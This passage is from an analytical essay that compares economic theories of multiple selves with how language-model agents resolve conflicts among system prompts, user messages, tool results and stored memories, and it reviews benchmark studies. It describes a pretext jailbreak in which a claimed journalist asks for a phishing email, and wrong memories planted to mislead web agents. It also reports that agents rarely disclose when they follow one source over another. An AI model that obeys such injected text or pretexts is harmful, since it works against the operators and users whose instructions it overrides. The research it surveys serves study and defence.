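Another of the group's experiments tested what happens when several sources agree. Two or more sources gave one instruction and a smaller number gave another. The model with order and strengths predicted how often the larger side would win by adding up its members' chances. It predicted about 68 or 69 percent in almost every setting. The actual rates ranged from 3 points lower to 7 points higher, and they were clearly higher in half of the 26 settings. Adding strengths therefore works fairly well when sources agree, but this is an easy test because the predictions hardly differed from one model to another.

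It is hard to say how these results apply to a working agent, because Claude Opus 5 agents wrote the study's instructions for the benchmark, and most are only one line long. When the researchers placed the instructions from 50 scenarios inside realistic prompts, files and notes, the success rate of an early operator policy fell by 15 and 30 points in the two gpt-oss models, and from 47 to 15 percent in Qwen3.5-122B without reasoning. The longer texts changed more than realism, but strengths that shift this much would have to be estimated again for each product. The study also includes no closed frontier models, whose developers train them heavily on conflicts of this kind.

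Users would rarely notice such conflicts from the replies. By the researchers' keyword count, at most 2.9 percent of the replies that followed one source in a pairwise conflict mentioned the disagreement or hedged about it. If the agent followed a tool result instead of the programmer's note, the programmer would usually see only a finished file in an unexpected folder.

### A graph of priorities that may contain loops

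Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?*, give up fixed strengths altogether. Their priority graph has a point for each instruction or value and an arrow from A₁ to A₂ whenever

M(D, A₁, C) > M(D, A₂, C),

where *D* is the model's decision, *C* is the context and *M* measures how far the decision favours an instruction. Nothing prevents the arrows from forming a loop, with A₁ over A₂, A₂ over A₃ and A₃ over A₁, much like the majority cycles of the as-if selves. No set of source strengths could produce a loop, because numbers always line up in order.

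The arrows can also change with the context. A model might rank creativity above factual accuracy for a novelist and do the reverse for a researcher. Tang and colleagues worry that attackers will exploit this. In their example, someone claims to be a journalist investigating a company that dumps toxic waste, and asks for a convincing phishing email to obtain its documents. The story is meant to make the model rank justice above safety. Tang and colleagues propose that the model check such stories against news archives and legal databases before acting on them, and return to a safe default ranking if the story turns out to be false.

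The paper posits loops and shifting priorities but has no experiments that measure either. It says *M* could be anything from a log-probability to a more complex score, but doesn't define it. Without a definition of *M*, nobody can draw an arrow from data or find out whether a loop exists.

WhoWins shows that Qwen 3 models usually follow the later of two messages, which could easily lead an experimenter to find a false loop. Suppose the model reads the user's instruction and then a tool result in one trial, the tool result and then a note in a second, and the note and then the user's instruction in a third. The tool result would usually beat the user's instruction, the note would beat the tool result, and the user's instruction would beat the note. This would look like a loop even though the model had only followed the later message each time. A real loop would have to persist after controlling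 for order, role and wording.

Kariyappa and Suh's experiment with unrelated conversation and the message-boundary results both give better support to the claim that priorities depend on context. But an arrow gives less information than a strength, because it shows which instruction wins more often but not by how much. If complete pairwise rates cannot settle a three-way conflict between A, B and C, the arrows cannot either.

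### Up to twelve declared levels

A developer can avoid estimating strengths by writing the ranking into the prompt. Laddha and colleagues tested this by giving models two conflicting instructions, each with a priority number from 1 to 6, and a rule that the lower number wins. Among replies that followed one of the two instructions, the share that obeyed the rule ranged from 51 percent in the smallest Qwen 3.5 model to 99 percent in Qwen3.5-27B with reasoning on. Reasoning raised this share in most of the Qwen models, including from 76 to 95 percent in Qwen3.5-122B. When replies that followed neither instruction were counted as failures, the best figure fell from 99 to 87 percent. On that count, the data rule out a 95 percent success rate for any pair of priority levels in any setting.

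In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 levels and included closed models. They argue that the usual handful of roles is too coarse for agents, since a group chat can have administrators, moderators and ordinary members who all write as "users". Their benchmark has 853 tasks, half of them programming problems. A typical programming task comes with 12 style instructions, some of which conflict, such as indenting with two spaces, with four or with tabs. Each instruction has a number that gives its rank, and the model must follow the highest-ranked instruction in each conflict.

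The best of the 13 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7 percent of the tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 39.4 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 33.2 percent. A model passes a task only if its code works and satisfies every instruction that survives the ranking, six on average. A model that satisfied each of six instructions 87 percent of the time, independently, would pass only 43 percent of such tasks, so the scores do not mean that models resolve most individual conflicts wrongly. Human checks of the benchmark suggest that a perfect model could pass at least 80 percent.

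Zhang and colleagues also made three versions of the programming tasks, increasing the number of levels while keeping the number of surviving instructions the same. Going from six levels to 12 lowered the accuracy of the six models they tested by 7 to 24 points. They attribute the drop to the models' failure to cope with more levels, but the number of conflicts also rose, from none to as many as 11, and may be the cause instead.

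They cite GPT-5's score of more than 99 percent on tests such as protecting a system prompt from a user who asks for it, as evidence that skill with two levels does not carry over to many. But GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 are different models, and protecting a prompt has little in common with resolving conflicts among a dozen rules about code style. The comparison shows that success on the familiar test does not guarantee success on the new one, but it does not explain why.

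Changing the notation while keeping the ranks the same gave more telling evidence about the as-if-selves view. The default notation numbers the instructions 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the lowest number wins. An alternative gives them scores such as 82, 61 and 40, and the highest wins. Switching to scores lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 on programming tasks by about 8 points each. The researchers then changed each score by up to 3 without altering the order. In five of six models, at least 8 percent of the tasks went from pass to fail or from fail to pass. Some of that may be ordinary variation between runs, but a chooser that applied a fixed ranking would have no reason to treat scores of 82 and 61 differently from scores of 80 and 63.

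The amount of reasoning made a larger difference than the notation. GPT-5.4 passed 15.5 percent of the programming tasks with no reasoning and 60.9 percent at high effort, so a low score can reflect too little reasoning as well as an inability to rank instructions. Companies have since released stronger models than any of the 13. The benchmark also puts all the conflicting instructions in one message, with different tags but the same chat role. It therefore doesn't show whether results from two-source conflicts would predict how a closed frontier model handles conflicts among a real system prompt, user message and tool result.

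## Sources that speak at once and selves that follow one another

In the language models that Laddha and colleagues tested, the order of conflicting instructions often affected which one prevailed. The models of Strotz and Laibson would apply to a single prompt if text near the start of a context behaved like an earlier self and text near the end like a later one. Whether this comparison holds depends on what their models require.

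### A plan that changes overnight

Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, write the total utility of a present-biased person at date *t* as

Uₜ = uₜ + β(δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + δ³uₜ₊₃ + …),

where *u* is the pleasure or displeasure the person feels in one period. The factor δ marks down each further period of delay. The factor β, which lies between 0 and 1, marks down everything that is not happening now. Estimates usually put δ close to 1 and β well below it.

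Suppose β is 0.6 and δ is 1, and a person can have 100 units of pleasure today or 120 tomorrow. Today's self values the 120 at 0.6 × 120 = 72 and takes the 100. A day earlier, both rewards are in the future, so the person multiplies both by 0.6 and prefers the 120, at 72 to 60. The person therefore plans to wait but takes the 100 when the day comes, without having learned anything new. The units must measure pleasure rather than money because people can borrow and save, so they need not enjoy money on the day they receive it.

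How the person responds to this depends on the β they expect their later selves to have. Suppose it is Monday and the person will choose on Tuesday. A naive person forecasts a β of 1, expects Tuesday's self to compare 100 with 120, and sees no problem. A sophisticated person forecasts 0.6 and knows that Tuesday's self will take the 100. Monday's self values the two outcomes at 60 and 72, so it would give up as much as 12 units of Monday's pleasure to remove the option of taking the 100. Many people forecast a β somewhere between 0.6 and 1. Tuesday's self waits only if β × 120 is more than 100, which requires a β above about 0.83. Anyone who forecasts a β higher than that will give up nothing on Monday to commit, and will take the 100 on Tuesday anyway.

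Beliefs about later selves can also change a choice without any outside commitment. Suppose the same offer comes up four days running, and the person thinks of today's choice as settling all four. Taking the smaller quantity every time is worth 100 + 3 × 60 = 280, and waiting every time is worth 4 × 72 = 288. The person now waits, although they would take the smaller quantity if they were choosing for today alone. *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control* (Ainslie, 2012) bases an account of willpower on this effect. Ainslie prefers a different curve, reward ÷ (1 + *k* × delay), which stays higher at long delays and so gives a series of distant rewards more combined weight. In one experiment Ainslie cites, far more students held out for larger, later sums when they chose for five occasions at once than when they chose each time. Rats choosing amounts of sugar water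 for three trials at once also waited more.

The multiple-selves account needs benefits that arrive at different times, a self that controls the choice at each date, and a belief about what later selves will do. A preference reversal alone doesn't prove that successive selves exist, even in people. Ericson and Laibson describe models that can produce the same reversal with a single self that finds it unpleasant to resist temptation. The two accounts differ over commitment. The single self might pay to remove a temptation it would have resisted anyway, but a present-biased person pays only if the removal changes the choice.

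### Two instructions, one moment of choice

In the invoice job, the company's ban on unapproved publishing may be months old and the programmer's request a minute old. The model reads both before it produces its next word, and both concern what it does tonight. Their conflict doesn't involve choosing between a small benefit now and a larger one later, so the discount factors β and δ don't apply to it. The programmer may well be weighing tonight's deadline against next week's repairs, but that trade-off is the programmer's, and it would be the same wherever the request appeared in the context.

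The system prompt also never controlled the agent at an earlier date. In the savings example, the January self acts in January and leaves the March self with whatever is in the bank. A system prompt, however, affects behaviour only when the model reads it, together with everything people have written since the company wrote it.

The company's staff may have banned unapproved publishing because they foresaw that users would ask for it. A sophisticated self also commits in advance, but it does so because it expects its own wishes to change, whereas the staff would have been forecasting other people's requests. The ban's authority also comes from its rank in the hierarchy rather than when it was written, so a system message that arrived after the programmer's request would still outrank that request.

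A coding agent's runs do follow one another much as selves do. The software runs the model again after each tool result, so one job can contain dozens of runs, each starting with the files that earlier runs changed. But each run normally receives the system prompt and the user message again, so the sources themselves do not follow one another. The same network also makes the choice every time. Training might give it a preference for finishing early, but that preference would be the model's own and would not create a conflict between the company's instructions and the programmer's.

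### Distance in the text as a substitute for delay

A theorist could apply the mathematics of discounting to an instruction's distance from the start of the answer instead of to delay. The weight of an instruction, *D*, would fall steadily as that distance grows, just as the exponential, present-biased and hyperbolic curves all fall with delay. Recent text would then count for more, as immediate pleasure does.

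This version makes a prediction that survives any difference in source strength. Take one instruction from the user and one from a saved note, and test them in both orders. Write *r* for the weight of the later position divided by the weight of the earlier one, and *s* for the user's strength divided by the note's. If each instruction's chance of prevailing is its share of the total, the later one prevails at an average rate of

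½ [ rs/(rs + 1) + r/(r + s) ].

When *r* is 1, this is one half, whatever *s* is. Both terms rise with *r*. With *r* = 2 and *s* = 3, for example, the later instruction prevails 86 percent of the time when it is the user's and 40 percent when it is the note's, an average of 63 percent. So if weight falls with distance, the later instruction must prevail more than half the time.

Laddha and colleagues tested such a pair in both orders. In the Qwen 3 models they tested, the later instruction usually won when the two were in separate messages, but the earlier one won at least 72 percent of the time when both were in one message. A curve that falls steadily with distance can't produce both results. One that rises with distance would fit only the single-message result.

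The theorist could treat each message as a day, so that lines in the same message share a date. Then *r* would be 1 within a message, and each line should win half the time. To explain the first line's advantage, the theorist would have to add a separate rule that favours it and has nothing to do with delay. A developer who believed in simple discounting would move an important policy as late as possible. Moving it to a later message helps in some of these models, but moving it to a lower line of the same message can backfire.

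The comparison with time has a more basic flaw. Software can change the order of a prompt, putting the same note before the request in one trial and after it in the next, but the order of events in time is fixed. An effect of prompt order is a fact about how a model processes text, and it can exist without any disagreement between an earlier and a later chooser.

### What one session leaves to the next

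An agent's sessions do follow one another like successive selves when it writes a note in one session and reads it in another. The earlier session controlled the agent while it lasted and can no longer revise the note. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, studied agents that learn this way, with no change to the underlying model. Each agent worked through training tasks for ten rounds, storing material from its attempts and using it in later ones. The researchers then tested it on tasks it had not practised.

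Some versions stored records of what the agent did and how it turned out, some stored rules that the model had inferred from such records, and some stored both. Wang and colleagues were worried about a loop they call error reproduction, in which a mistaken rule leads the agent to act wrongly, the record of that action is stored, and the model later infers the same mistaken rule from the record. Deleting the original rule doesn't necessarily end the loop, because the records made under its influence remain. Their remedy, Anti-Persistence, keeps the records, writes new guidance for each task when it seems useful, and discards it afterwards.

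These are the success rates, in percent, on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks:

| What the agent kept between tasks | Llama-4-Scout | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.4 | 27.2 | 44.2 |
| Rules | 18.9 | 34.0 | 46.7 |
| Records | 20.0 | 43.8 | 51.7 |
| Records and rules | 7.2 | 36.3 | 56.3 |
| Records, with temporary guidance | 30.6 | 52.6 | 54.1 |

Llama did worse with both records and rules than with no memory, but Gemma did better with both than with either alone. Anti-Persistence also uses past results to decide how to use the records, so its advantage can't come entirely from discarding rules. Wang and colleagues found associations between earlier and later rules that are consistent with error reproduction, but these could have other causes.

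In Strotz's models, the earlier and later selves have different preferences. The sessions in these experiments share the goal of succeeding at the task, and an early session harms a later one by passing on a mistake.

### Following a bad note

Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026), in *The Compliance Trap*, tested how web-browsing agents respond to a short written memory placed in their context. The memory was helpful, wrong, or about a different task on the same site. For a task about posting a product review, the helpful memory directs the agent to the product's page. The wrong one directs it to the account's "My Reviews" section and includes a warning that the form on the product page often fails to load. The agent saw the memory only at the first step, at every step, or only from the third step on. People wrote some of the memories and Claude Opus 4.7 drafted the rest. None came from an earlier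 session of the agent, so the experiment does not measure how good agents' own notes are.

Chen and colleagues showed five models a wrong memory at every step of 77 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark built on working copies of websites. All five followed the memory's first recommendation at similar rates, between 63 and 72 percent. In the tasks where the models followed it, Qwen3.5-27B's success rate fell from 49.0 to 23.5 percent, and Gemini-3-Flash's fell from 46.3 to 27.8 percent. The drops for the other three models were small enough to be due to chance. The researchers had chosen these tasks because memory changed the outcome for at least one Qwen model, and this selection exaggerates the effect.

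They therefore built a second benchmark of 231 longer tasks, each with a trap designed in advance. The success rates below, in percent, are for memories shown at every step. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

| Model | No memory | Helpful memory | Wrong memory | Share of successes lost to the wrong memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 32.9 | 62.3 | 6.9 | 79% |
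| Qwen3.5-27B | 22.5 | 53.2 | 1.3 | 94% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 12.1 | 42.0 | 1.3 | 89% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.8 | 36.3 | 1.3 | 88% |

Memories about a different task changed the success rate by less than 3 percentage points, so the wrong advice caused the harm, not the extra text. Gemini-3-Flash, the strongest of the four models, lost the smallest share of its unaided success rate. Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger agents suffer more damage, which is true in percentage points, but a model that succeeds in 11 percent of tasks can lose at most 11 points.

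A wrong memory could do harm even after it was removed. In the WebArena tasks, showing Qwen3.5-27B the wrong memory only at the first step did about two-fifths as much damage as showing it throughout. The agent had already acted on the memory, so later steps had to start from wherever those actions had led. When the wrong memory stayed in view, the two Qwen models returned to the path they took without a memory in only 13 percent of the cases where they had left it, and the two Gemma models did so in just under a third. Successive selves depend on one another in this way, since each must deal with the results of what the last one did.

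Placement, however, hardly mattered. Moving the wrong memory from the system prompt to the bottom of each page description changed the damage by at most half a point. Laddha and colleagues found large order effects when a note competed with another explicit instruction, whereas here the memory competed only with the model's default way of doing the task.

### Whether to trust an earlier session

An agent that knows its notes may be wrong could check them all. The forum essay *On Defecting On Yourself* compares a person's distrust of their past self to a prisoner's dilemma played across time. Someone afraid of poisoned food always has a reason to test the next meal, since one test takes little effort. Over a lifetime the effort adds up, and if poisoning is rare, never testing would be better than always testing. The best option would be to test this once and never again. But a person who makes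 one exception gives their future self no reason to believe it will be the last, so the only stable patterns are to test always or never.

On their second benchmark, Chen and colleagues tested general suspicion in an agent by putting a warning to verify before acting in front of each memory. In Qwen3.5-27B, the warning reduced the damage from wrong memories by 17.2 points, but it also reduced the gain from helpful ones by 11.0. If a fraction *p* of the memories are wrong and the rest are helpful, the warning helps overall only when 17.2*p* is more than 11.0(1 − *p*), which means when more than 39 percent of the memories are wrong.

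A more selective policy did better in their tests. The agent first tried each task without a memory and used a helpful one only if that attempt failed. On the WebArena tasks, Qwen3.5-27B succeeded 50.6 percent of the time with this policy, compared with 41.6 percent when the memory was always present. The policy requires knowing that the first attempt failed and being able to try again. An agent that has already published a faulty invoice fix may not be able to try again.

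Distrust can also persist when every session has the same aims and predicts the others correctly. Suppose an agent does one job a day, and each session can rely on its notes (worth 2), recheck them all (worth 1), or discard them and start from nothing (worth 0). Every session cares about the total from that day on, with each day worth 0.9 times the day before. Suppose also that sessions recheck every day, but once any session relies on the notes unchecked, all later sessions discard them. Rechecking then yields 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, while relying on the notes yields 2 today and nothing afterwards. So each session rechecks, although relying on the notes every day would be worth 20 to all of them.

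This is a game between temporal instances, meaning the same agent at different dates, and it needs no present bias. Its weakness is the threat, because even if a session did rely on the notes, the next one would do better by relying on them than by discarding them, whatever its successors did. Selves who reconsidered every day would therefore not carry out the punishment. A language model might do so if its notes stated the pattern as a rule and it followed the rule without checking whether it still made sense. The models that Chen and colleagues tested often followed bad advice in that way, though nobody has shown that agents write themselves such rules.

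Human selves may face the same problem. Jamison and Wegener pointed out in *Multiple Selves in Intertemporal Choice* (2009) that games between a person's selves usually have a good equilibrium and a bad one. In the good one, a dieter or smoker holds out because a single lapse would lead every later self to lapse too. More boldly, they also claimed that people literally treat their future selves as other people and use the same brain systems to think about both. Much of their evidence comes from a brain-scanning study of 16 people who chose between immediate and delayed money. Activity in a region used to think about other minds fell as the delay grew, and fell more in people who discounted the future more heavily (a correlation of 0.74). Jamison and Wegener acknowledge that the region is also active in other kinds of thinking, so its activity can't show that a person is thinking about a future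 self as someone else.

The comparison fits an AI agent better than a person in one respect. A person wakes up with yesterday's memories, but a new session has only what the software puts in its context, so it may have no more information about the last session than a colleague would. The comparison fits worse in another respect, because unless the company has replaced the model in the meantime, the same network wrote the note and is now reading it, so there is no gap in affection or patience of the kind that Jamison and Wegener describe. Their proposal still applies to the need to predict a reader who lacks today's context.

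The saved note in the invoice job fails on this point. It records that the programmer prefers to skip the slow tests but leaves out the deadline that explained why. A later session may follow the note when there is no deadline, even if it notices that the note is out of date. *STALE* (2026), a benchmark of 400 scenarios in which new information quietly makes a stored memory invalid, found that models can recognise an outdated memory without acting on the newer information. They were also easily misled by questions that assumed the old information was still true. Human sophistication has a similar limit, since knowing that Tuesday's self will take the 100 doesn't prevent it.

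The successive-selves model's account of control and inheritance applies to notes, files and rules that the agent wrote in earlier sessions. An earlier session can bind a later one, mislead it or lose its trust. Present-biased discounting doesn't apply even there, because nothing in these experiments suggests that a session favours its own day over the next. The model adds nothing for a system prompt, a user message and a tool result in the same context, unless one person wrote conflicting instructions at different times, as Schrage's finance officer did. In that case, the successive selves are the officer's.

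## Instructions without payoffs

Theories in which selves follow one another fit an AI agent badly, because its instruction sources reach the model together. Theories in which the selves coexist avoid this problem. But in those theories, when two selves want different things, the result depends on how much each has to gain, and a system prompt and a user message have nothing to gain.

### Resisting a hamburger

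Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, describe a person who decides in the morning where to have lunch. The person isn't hungry yet and prefers a vegetarian dish, *x*, to a hamburger, *y*. At lunchtime the hamburger will be tempting. The person can go to a vegetarian restaurant, or go somewhere that serves both and try to resist. Gul and Pesendorfer give the value of a menu as

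U(menu) = the highest u + v on the menu − the highest v on the menu.

Here *u* is the commitment ranking, which measures what a meal is worth when nothing else is available, and *v* is the temptation ranking, which measures the urge for it. Suppose the vegetarian dish *x* has *u*(*x*) = 10 and *v*(*x*) = 0, and the hamburger *y* has *u*(*y*) = 0 and *v*(*y*) = 4. The person picks the vegetarian dish when both are offered, since *u* + *v* is 10 for the dish and 4 for the hamburger. The menu with both meals is worth 10 − 4 = 6, where the 4 is the cost of self-control. A menu with only the vegetarian dish is worth 10, so the person would give up as much as 4 units to have the hamburger taken off the menu, even though they wouldn't eat it.

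Bénabou and Pycia, in *Dynamic Inconsistency and Self-Control* (2002), derive the same values from a contest between two selves who are both present at lunchtime. The doer cares only about *v*. The planner cares about *u* + *v*. Each spends effort to get its way, much as interest groups lobby a government, and the planner's chance of winning is its share of the total effort:

planner's chance = r_P / (r_P + r_D).

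Each self chooses its effort to maximise its expected payoff minus that effort. What matters to a self is its stake, the difference between winning and losing. The planner's stake is 10 − 4 = 6 and the doer's is 4 − 0 = 4. If S_P and S_D stand for the stakes, the efforts at which neither self wants to change are

r_P = S_P² S_D / (S_P + S_D)² and r_D = S_P S_D² / (S_P + S_D)².

With stakes of 6 and 4, the planner exerts 1.44 units of effort, the doer exerts 0.96, and the planner wins 60 percent of the time. By the morning self's standard, lunch is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, the same as before. Gul and Pesendorfer's person always resists, which lowers their welfare by 4, whereas Bénabou and Pycia's person gives in 40 percent of the time. To make the two accounts match, Bénabou and Pycia leave the selves' efforts out of the person's welfare, reasoning that the morning self cares only about what gets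 eaten.

The model also includes a salience term, θ, for cues such as the smell of a grill. θ multiplies the doer's effort when it is compared with the planner's, so the odds of giving in become θ*r*_D to *r*_P. The next table shows what happens if the temptation falls by half, to *v*(*y*) = 2, or if salience triples.

| | Planner's stake | Doer's stake | Planner's effort | Doer's effort | Planner wins |
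|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 6 | 4 | 1.44 | 0.96 | 60% |
| Temptation halved | 8 | 2 | 1.28 | 0.32 | 80% |
| Salience tripled | 6 | 4 | 1.33 | 0.89 | 33% |

When the temptation falls, the planner has more to gain but exerts less effort, because the doer resists less. When salience triples, the stakes and the 3-to-2 ratio of efforts stay the same, but the doer wins two thirds of the time.

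### A system prompt in the planner's place

In the invoice job, the company's ban on unapproved publishing would be the planner, and the programmer's request to publish tonight would be the doer. But neither instruction has a payoff. If the agent publishes, the company may suffer, but the system prompt does not change. Without payoffs there is no reason for effort, and neither instruction exerts any while the model reads it.

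The two texts also don't change in response to each other. The planner in the table eased off when its opponent weakened, but the ban has the same wording whether the programmer asks politely or in capitals. Punishment is impossible too, because nothing can make a user message worse off, whereas Shefrin and Thaler's planner can make a doer feel guilty about overspending.

The selves could also bargain in principle. In the original case, they spend 2.4 units of effort between them to produce a 60 percent chance for the planner. If they agreed to draw lots at those odds instead, the planner's expected payoff would rise from 6.16 to 7.6 and the doer's from 0.64 to 1.6. Bénabou and Pycia's selves have no way to make this deal, but both would want it. A ban and a request involve no wasted effort, so a bargain between them would save nothing.

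Only salience has a counterpart in text. A company can repeat its ban, put it in capitals or move it to a more prominent place, and any of these may change how often the model obeys. But salience alone makes a much weaker theory. Without effort, the odds are a fixed number for each pair of sources, which is Luce's rule again. In the contest, the stakes explain why the planner wins 60 percent of the time and predict that it will win 80 percent of the time when the temptation falls by half. With text, someone has to measure the odds and remeasure them after each change. The effect of emphasis also depends on the model. In Balp-Straffon and colleagues' tests, the same emphatic sentence made gpt-oss-20b much more obedient but hardly affected Llama-3.1-8B.

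One extreme case of Gul and Pesendorfer's theory is easier to apply to instructions without payoffs. If resisting temptation is too difficult, the person chooses whatever is most tempting and uses the commitment ranking only to break ties. The choice then depends only on how *u* and *v* each rank the options, not on the sizes of their values. An instruction hierarchy likewise needs only an order, not a measure of how strong anyone's preferences are.

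### One named option is not a ranking

Some theories of coexisting selves use only each self's ranking of the options, with no measure of how strongly it prefers one to another. In *Reason-based choice*, de Clippel and Eliaz (2012) describe two selves who settle on an option by bargaining. Each self gives an option one point for every available option that it ranks lower. Every option then has two scores, and the person picks the option whose lower score is highest.

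This rule produces the compromise effect, people's tendency to choose a middle option once a more extreme one is added. Suppose the company ranks testing plans by thoroughness and the programmer ranks them by speed. If the only options are running half the tests or none, each is one party's favourite and they tie. If running every test is also an option, running half wins, with one point from each side.

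Companies and programmers usually write instructions like "Run every test" or "Skip the tests", which name one option without ranking the others.

| Plan | Scores from full rankings (company, programmer) | Scores from the two instructions (company, programmer) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every test | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Run half the tests | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Run no tests | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |

In the last column, each plan's lower score is 0, so the rule can't choose between them. Running half the tests, previously the obvious compromise, is now the only plan that disobeys both instructions.

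A capable model might still work out that the company would rather have half the tests than none, but it would be inferring that ranking from what it knows about companies and software, not getting it from the instruction. Some instructions do rank the options themselves. "Keep costs low" orders every plan by price, and the majority cycle among the three testing plans depended on instructions of this kind. A ban only sorts responses into permitted and forbidden, which is enough for the hierarchy that Guo and colleagues trained but too little for bargaining or majority voting.

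The richer theories require more than a complete ranking. In Liu and colleagues' game, Hot and Cold each have a rate at which they would give up the ordinary good for a little more of the temptation good, and Hot's rate is always higher. Those rates determine what each of them buys. The instructions "keep costs low" and "be quick" don't specify such a rate, so they don't establish whether saving five dollars is worth a ten-minute wait, and different models could reasonably give different answers.

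### Authors who revise their instructions

A defender of the human theories can reply that the people who write these texts have payoffs. A company that finds users talking its agent out of the ban can rewrite the system prompt, and users who notice can find new wording. Over several weeks, two parties with stakes in the outcome would be responding to each other, as the planner and the doer do.

This seems right about the authors, but their contest differs from Bénabou and Pycia's in how much effort it takes. The planner stops at 1.44 because the burden of further effort would outweigh the benefit. Typing "this is critical" takes almost no effort. If more emphasis always improved an author's odds and took no effort, each author would do better by adding more, and there would be no levels of emphasis at which both would stop. Real prompts do end, perhaps because emphasis stops working or crowds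 out other instructions. But that limit comes from how the model responds to the text, not from how much the authors care.

The programmer and the company also respond at different speeds. If the agent asks for approval tonight, the programmer can send an angrier message within seconds. The company wrote one system prompt for all its customers and probably won't see the conversation until later, if at all. A theory of the contest between them has to cover many jobs and many users. It can't explain a single run by treating the ban as a player that adjusts to the programmer.

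### Preferences that belong to the model

Another reply is that training might give the model tastes of its own, so at least one party to the conflict would have something like a payoff. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, looked for one such taste, an attitude to risk. In their basic test, a model chooses between a gamble with equal chances of 20 tokens or nothing and a sure payment of 5 to 15 tokens. The size of the sure payment at which the model switches from the gamble shows how much it dislikes risk.

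Newer full-size OpenAI models were less cautious. GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49, which the researchers count as neutral towards risk. Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse than the other recent models and less consistent. Its switching point moved by as much as 1.46 tokens depending on whether the sure payments appeared all together or one at a time. The same change made no difference to GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6.

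Some models have steady dispositions that don't change with rewording, but it is less clear that these are preferences in the sense the human theories need. Mikaelson and colleagues found that many of the newest models are surprisingly insensitive to what the gamble is for, and treat each case as a numerical calculation. This looks more like a decision procedure than a desire for tokens or money. The researchers say they haven't established that the models have coherent utilities.

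The value a model places on other people's interests can be much less steady. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) tested how much money would lead six models to accept an inconvenience on a user's behalf, with offers from €0.10 to €1,000. Prompting in a language other than English nearly always raised the sum, in some cases about a hundredfold. A planner would have great difficulty managing a doer whose preferences changed this much with the language of the offer.

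Even a stable preference would belong to the model, not to the instructions it reads. A cautious model might refuse to publish the invoice fix tonight, and an observer might then conclude that the system prompt has a strong influence. But the same caution would make the model less likely to follow a system prompt that demanded quick releases. In such a contest, the model's own leaning would be a player with a stake in the outcome, while the ban and the request would still have none.

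### Stakes written into the prompt

A prompt can also describe payoffs for the model to act on. Manoranjan and Gaikwad (*When Personas Override Payoffs*, 2026) tested whether models do so when they also have a role to play. Four copies of a model played an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen. Each chose between two actions. The industrialist, for example, could pollute or produce cleanly. The researchers checked whether the four choices formed a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could gain by changing its own action alone.

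In 41 of the 53 scenarios, the environmentally friendly choices form an equilibrium. The other 12 describe economic crises, and in these the equilibrium is for everyone to choose self-interest. In one debt crisis, polluting earns the industrialist at least 9.5 points whatever the others do, while clean production never earns more than 3. The researchers varied whether each player had a role description and whether it saw a table of payoffs, and ran every scenario five times. The results table gives the percentage of games that ended in an equilibrium.

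| Model | Crisis scenarios: payoffs and roles | Crisis scenarios: payoffs, no roles | Green scenarios: payoffs and roles | Green scenarios: payoffs, no roles | Green scenarios: neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 65.0 | 97.6 | 52.7 | 95.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 | 90.0 | 74.6 | 16.6 | 96.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 0 | 99.5 | 93.2 | 97.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 0 | 0 | 90.2 | 50.2 | 98.0 |

In the crisis scenarios, no model reached the equilibrium when it was given a role description, even when the payoffs were shown. Without roles, the two Qwen models usually reached it if they were shown the payoffs. When the payoffs were hidden, the rate was at most 6.7 percent, with or without roles. The strongest evidence for this reply is therefore that described stakes can change what a model does, as they clearly did for the Qwen models.

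However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of roles. When Manoranjan and Gaikwad removed the role, they also added an instruction to choose an action based on the payoff information. Players without a role may have based their choices on the payoffs only because of that instruction.

The green scenarios also cast doubt on whether Qwen2.5-32B reasoned from the payoffs. It reached an equilibrium in 96.1 percent of those games with neither roles nor payoffs, but in only 16.6 percent once it saw the payoffs. A player that understood the table and expected the others to cooperate should have cooperated too. A model that took the selfish-looking action whenever it saw a table of points would do well in the crisis scenarios and badly in the green ones, much as this one did. Wording also mattered, since a typical scenario produced more than two different outcomes across seven versions of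 the role descriptions with the same payoffs. All four models are small and old by current standards, and stronger ones may calculate better.

A more exact test of whether described stakes act as payoffs is to multiply them all by the same number. In Bénabou and Pycia's contest, multiplying every payoff by ten multiplies both efforts by ten and leaves the planner's chance at 60 percent. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each do better by betraying the other, but both would be better off if neither did. According to game theory, multiplying all the penalties by the same number shouldn't change either player's choice.

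Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, ran this test on five commercial models over 10,000 games of ten rounds each. The basic penalties were 0, 2, 6 and 10, multiplied by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. Cooperation changed substantially with the factor, often in opposite directions in different models. When no penalty was above 1, all five models cooperated more when told "You are selfish" than when told "You are cooperative". At larger scales, the Claude and Gemini models cooperated more when told "You are cooperative".

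People also respond to the size of the stakes, though usually modestly, and for them a tenfold increase in money is a real change. In these games, nobody collected the penalties, so only the digits changed. Han and colleagues point out that the prediction of no change holds only for a player whose utility depends only on the stated penalty, and the prompts also contained a story about a police interrogation and a description of the player's character. But that concession supports the main objection, because a described penalty is one more piece of text that the model reads along with the others.

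Describing stakes can still be good practice. If the company wrote in its system prompt that a faulty release could cost its customers $50,000, and the programmer wrote that missing the deadline would cost $500, the model would have much more information about what each of them wanted to avoid. It would also have to decide whether to trust these figures, because the programmer could just as easily write $500,000.

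### Predictions that depend on payoffs

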